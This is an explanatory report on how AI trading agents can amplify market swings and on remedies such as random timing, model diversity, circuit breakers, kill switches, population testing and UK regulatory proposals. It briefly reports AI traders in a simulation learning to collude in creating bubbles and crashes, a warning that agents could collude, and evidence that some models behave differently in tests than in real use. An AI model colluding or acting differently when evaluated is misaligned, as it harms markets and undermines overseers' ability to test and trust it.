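Random timing reduces the number of agents that act on the same reading. If each of the 440 traders in the second row tosses a coin every round to decide whether to act, about 220 act each round, and the gain is again about −0.1. Software clients spread out their requests in the same way when they wait a random time before retrying.

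But the agents must check the price again when their turn comes. Suppose all 440 traders place an order every round, and the exchange carries out half of each order immediately and half one round later. Half of the selling then responds to an old price, and the swings keep growing by about 5 per cent per round. An exchange that delayed orders at random, without letting agents revise them, could fail to steady the price.

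Spreading out orders also gives other traders time to trade ahead of them. In October 1987, institutions anticipated the portfolio insurers' remaining sales and sold first. When the first to act does best, as with withdrawals from a fund that may run out of money, no agent will choose to wait, so the fund has to impose the delay.

Giving agents different information can also stop them from moving together, as when Ezaki and colleagues warned only a minority of drivers about crowding. The right mix of information depends on the model. In the two-server experiment, some models mostly ignored the private random numbers that could have made their copies act differently. In a share market, giving some traders worse information would also cost them money.

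### Different models

Using a variety of models reduces the shared error, because some of their mistakes cancel out. This variety reduces the loop gain only if the models also respond differently to price changes.

Suppose a market switches from one model to two equally accurate models with unrelated errors. The variance of the average error halves, so a typical starting disturbance is 29 per cent smaller. But if both models chase trends and the gain is still 1.2, the disturbance grows in two rounds to about the size it would have started at with one model.

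Models that respond differently at first may later respond alike, as happened during the bubbles in the six-model market of *Machine Spirits*. A regulator would therefore need to know how the models respond when prices are already far from normal.

Firms may not know how similar their systems are. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms considered highly material. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) reports that only 24 per cent of firms said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, and that 81 per cent relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances.

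### Different objectives

Instructions can change the direction of an agent's response as well as its strength. In Ouyang and Sui's trading market, telling agents not to chase trends and to focus on fundamental value brought the average price closer to 14.

Amplification can turn into damping when only some agents change. By ter Ellen and colleagues' estimates for US house prices, the gain is 1.11 when trend followers make up 60 per cent of the market. If a third of them became fundamentalists, the gain would fall to 0.97 and the gap would slowly close.

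But trend following is profitable while a bubble grows, so a firm whose agent does not follow the trend may lose clients, as Julian Robertson's fund did in 1999.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, went further in *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June 2026. She asked whether trading agents' objectives could include public policy goals. For example, an agent might lose points for selling quickly when buyers are scarce. But its owner would bear the full cost of holding back and share the benefit with the whole market, so firms are unlikely to adopt such an objective unless a rule also binds their competitors.

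Asking agents to consider the effects of their collective behaviour can also backfire, as it did when Ezaki and colleagues warned every driver about crowding. Focusing on fundamental value doesn't help if all the agents share the same wrong estimate of it.

### Halting the market

A circuit breaker stops trading when prices move by a set amount. Under the US rules described in Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017), trading stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent, and again at 13 per cent, unless it is after 3.25 p.m. A 20 per cent fall ends trading for the day.

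During a trading halt, nobody can respond to the price. When trading resumes, agents that follow the same rules will amplify price moves as much as before unless something else has changed. The five-second halt in May 2010 seems to have worked because buyers returned.

The main objection to trading halts is that traders may rush to sell before one, which can help cause it. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described this problem, known as the magnet effect, in 1994. Suppose investors who need to sell 100 shares would normally sell 50 now and 50 later, but sell all 100 now if they fear a halt. If every seller does this, a gain of 0.6 could become 1.2.

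China's experience in January 2016 seemed to confirm this. After a crash the previous summer, regulators introduced a 15-minute halt when the CSI 300 index of large companies moved by 5 per cent, and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, give the times at which the index reached each level:

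| | 4 January | 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Index down 5%, trading stops | 1.12 p.m. | 9.42 a.m. |
| Trading resumes | 1.27 p.m. | 9.57 a.m. |
| Index down 7%, market closes for the day | 1.33 p.m. | 9.58 a.m. |

On 7 January, the market was open for about 13 minutes in total. The next day, regulators suspended the circuit breakers, which had been in force for four trading days.

The speed of these falls doesn't prove that the circuit breakers caused them, because frightened investors might have sold just as quickly without the breakers. Jian and colleagues tested this with second-by-second data on index futures. As the index approached a trigger level, sudden price jumps became more likely. In a comparison period without circuit breakers, when the index also moved far enough to have triggered one, distance from the trigger level made no significant difference to the likelihood of jumps.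 Demand for immediate trading also rose near the trigger, while the supply of offers to trade did not, which fits a rush to trade.

However, Jian and colleagues found no change in volatility or in the overall probability of a price fall, so the effect appeared only in sudden jumps. The circuit breakers tripped on only two days, which is very little evidence for a general rule. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied the same two days and concluded that the halts failed to steady the market and delayed its adjustment to new information.

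Chinese exchanges also limit how far each share's price can move in a day, and these limits seem to have the opposite effect. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) examined trading from 2000 to 2011 and found that price movements slowed as shares approached the limits, especially when prices were falling. But investors have more reason to rush before a market-wide halt, because it stops them from trading any shares, while a limit on one share's price leaves them free to trade others.

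Studies of other markets disagree about whether the magnet effect exists. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which volatility and trading rise sharply as a halt approaches. In that model, a circuit breaker can still make investors better or worse off overall. A rush to sell is therefore a drawback of circuit breakers, but not necessarily a reason to abolish them.

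China's version was probably designed worse than most. Monash Lens suggests that 5 per cent was too low for such a volatile market and that more gradual stages might have worked better. After the first halt, a further fall of 2 percentage points would close the market for the day, so anyone who wanted to sell had a strong reason to sell immediately. In the US, the second halt comes only after a further fall of 6 points and lasts just 15 minutes.

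Breeden suggested that markets might need similar safeguards for AI, including kill switches that limit or stop trading if faulty models cause a crash. Switching off many agents at once is also risky, because some of them may be buying while everyone else is selling, as with the automatic pauses of May 2010. Germany's 50.2 hertz rule was a safety measure too, but it created a similar risk by requiring solar generators to switch off at the same frequency. A kill switch is safer if it stops agents gradually and first blocks the orders that push the price further in the direction it is already moving.

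### Testing whole populations

A developer can't find the loop gain by testing one agent, because the gain depends on how many agents there are. A test with only 20 of the 240 traders in the first row of the earlier table would show a gain of 0.1 instead of 1.2. Testing one agent also doesn't show how many of its mistakes other agents share.

Researchers could test a population of agents by running the same simulated market twice, with the price shifted by 10 in one run. If the two prices differ by 5 after the next round, the gain is about 0.5, and if they differ by 12, it is about 1.2. They would need to repeat the test many times to average out random variation, and then vary the number of agents and the mix of models. They should also give all the agents the same false news to measure the effect of a shared error.

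Such tests can reveal behaviour that nobody programmed. In another simulation by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, also described in the ECB slides, AI traders learned to create bubbles by trading aggressively together, then caused a crash by selling together. According to the slides, experiments with AI traders are easier to run on a large scale than experiments with people, and more informative about real markets. The second claim is plausible because the same algorithm can trade in both the simulation and the real market.

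But a simulation can still get the rest of the market wrong. Henning and colleagues tested the same two models as Ouyang and Sui in very similar markets but got quite different results, and GPT-4's effect on prices depended on its memory setting. A firm would therefore need to test the exact product it plans to release and retest it after every update. Breeden also pointed to evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use.

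No firm can test its agents against its competitors' private systems, so regulators may have to run some of these tests. The Bank of England already runs simulations with several rounds, in which financial firms learn what others have done and respond. Breeden said AI makes this work more important, and that central banks could eventually use a "digital twin" of the financial system to study how its participants interact.

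### Project Logos and official proposals

The main official experiment is Project Logos, run jointly by the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and two centres of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), last updated on 4 June, describes a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers. The researchers will compare the models with managers that follow simple fixed rules. They want to learn how the models interpret information and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less alike.

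According to a poster for BIS's *Project Logos*, the researchers also plan to study amplification under stress and test ways of changing the agents' behaviour. These tests could show which remedies work, especially if the researchers vary the number of agents as well as the models. The project is meant to produce a working prototype and a report, but it was still under way in late November 2026, and its partners had not announced any results.

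In April 2026, the Bank of England rejected a parliamentary committee's claim that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Bank said it was running simulations and working with other countries to study AI trading, with a focus on herding.

Few financial firms let AI agents trade by themselves. Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though she warned that this could change quickly. Of the 105 firms that completed the full version of the autumn survey, 80 per cent used agents, but only 2 per cent gave any of them broad autonomy, DIGIT reports. At most 9 per cent expected to have agents executing trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to 凤凰网,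 which cites the *Financial Times*.

The survey relies on firms' own reports, and it counts firms rather than the money they manage. A few large firms could move prices a lot even if most others kept people in charge.

In November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the financial system, warned that AI agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, which could do harm even if each agent worked as intended (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). The committee wants safeguards to increase as agents gain authority and independence. One of its members, Jonathan Hall, also warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and leave markets short of buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

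New rules so far seem to focus on individual firms and agents. PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) lists four subjects for the FCA's planned framework: an agent's identity, the authority its user has given it, who is accountable for it, and how it carries out transactions. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 23 November, then set out what the regulator expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The Financial Stability Board, an international body, recommends 12 practices for adopting AI, covering areas including management oversight, testing and incident handling.

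Rules like these don't directly limit the loop gain, because a thousand well-supervised agents can still all sell at once. But rules on identity could make other remedies possible, because an exchange can't slow or pause the agents running on a faulty model unless it knows which orders came from them.
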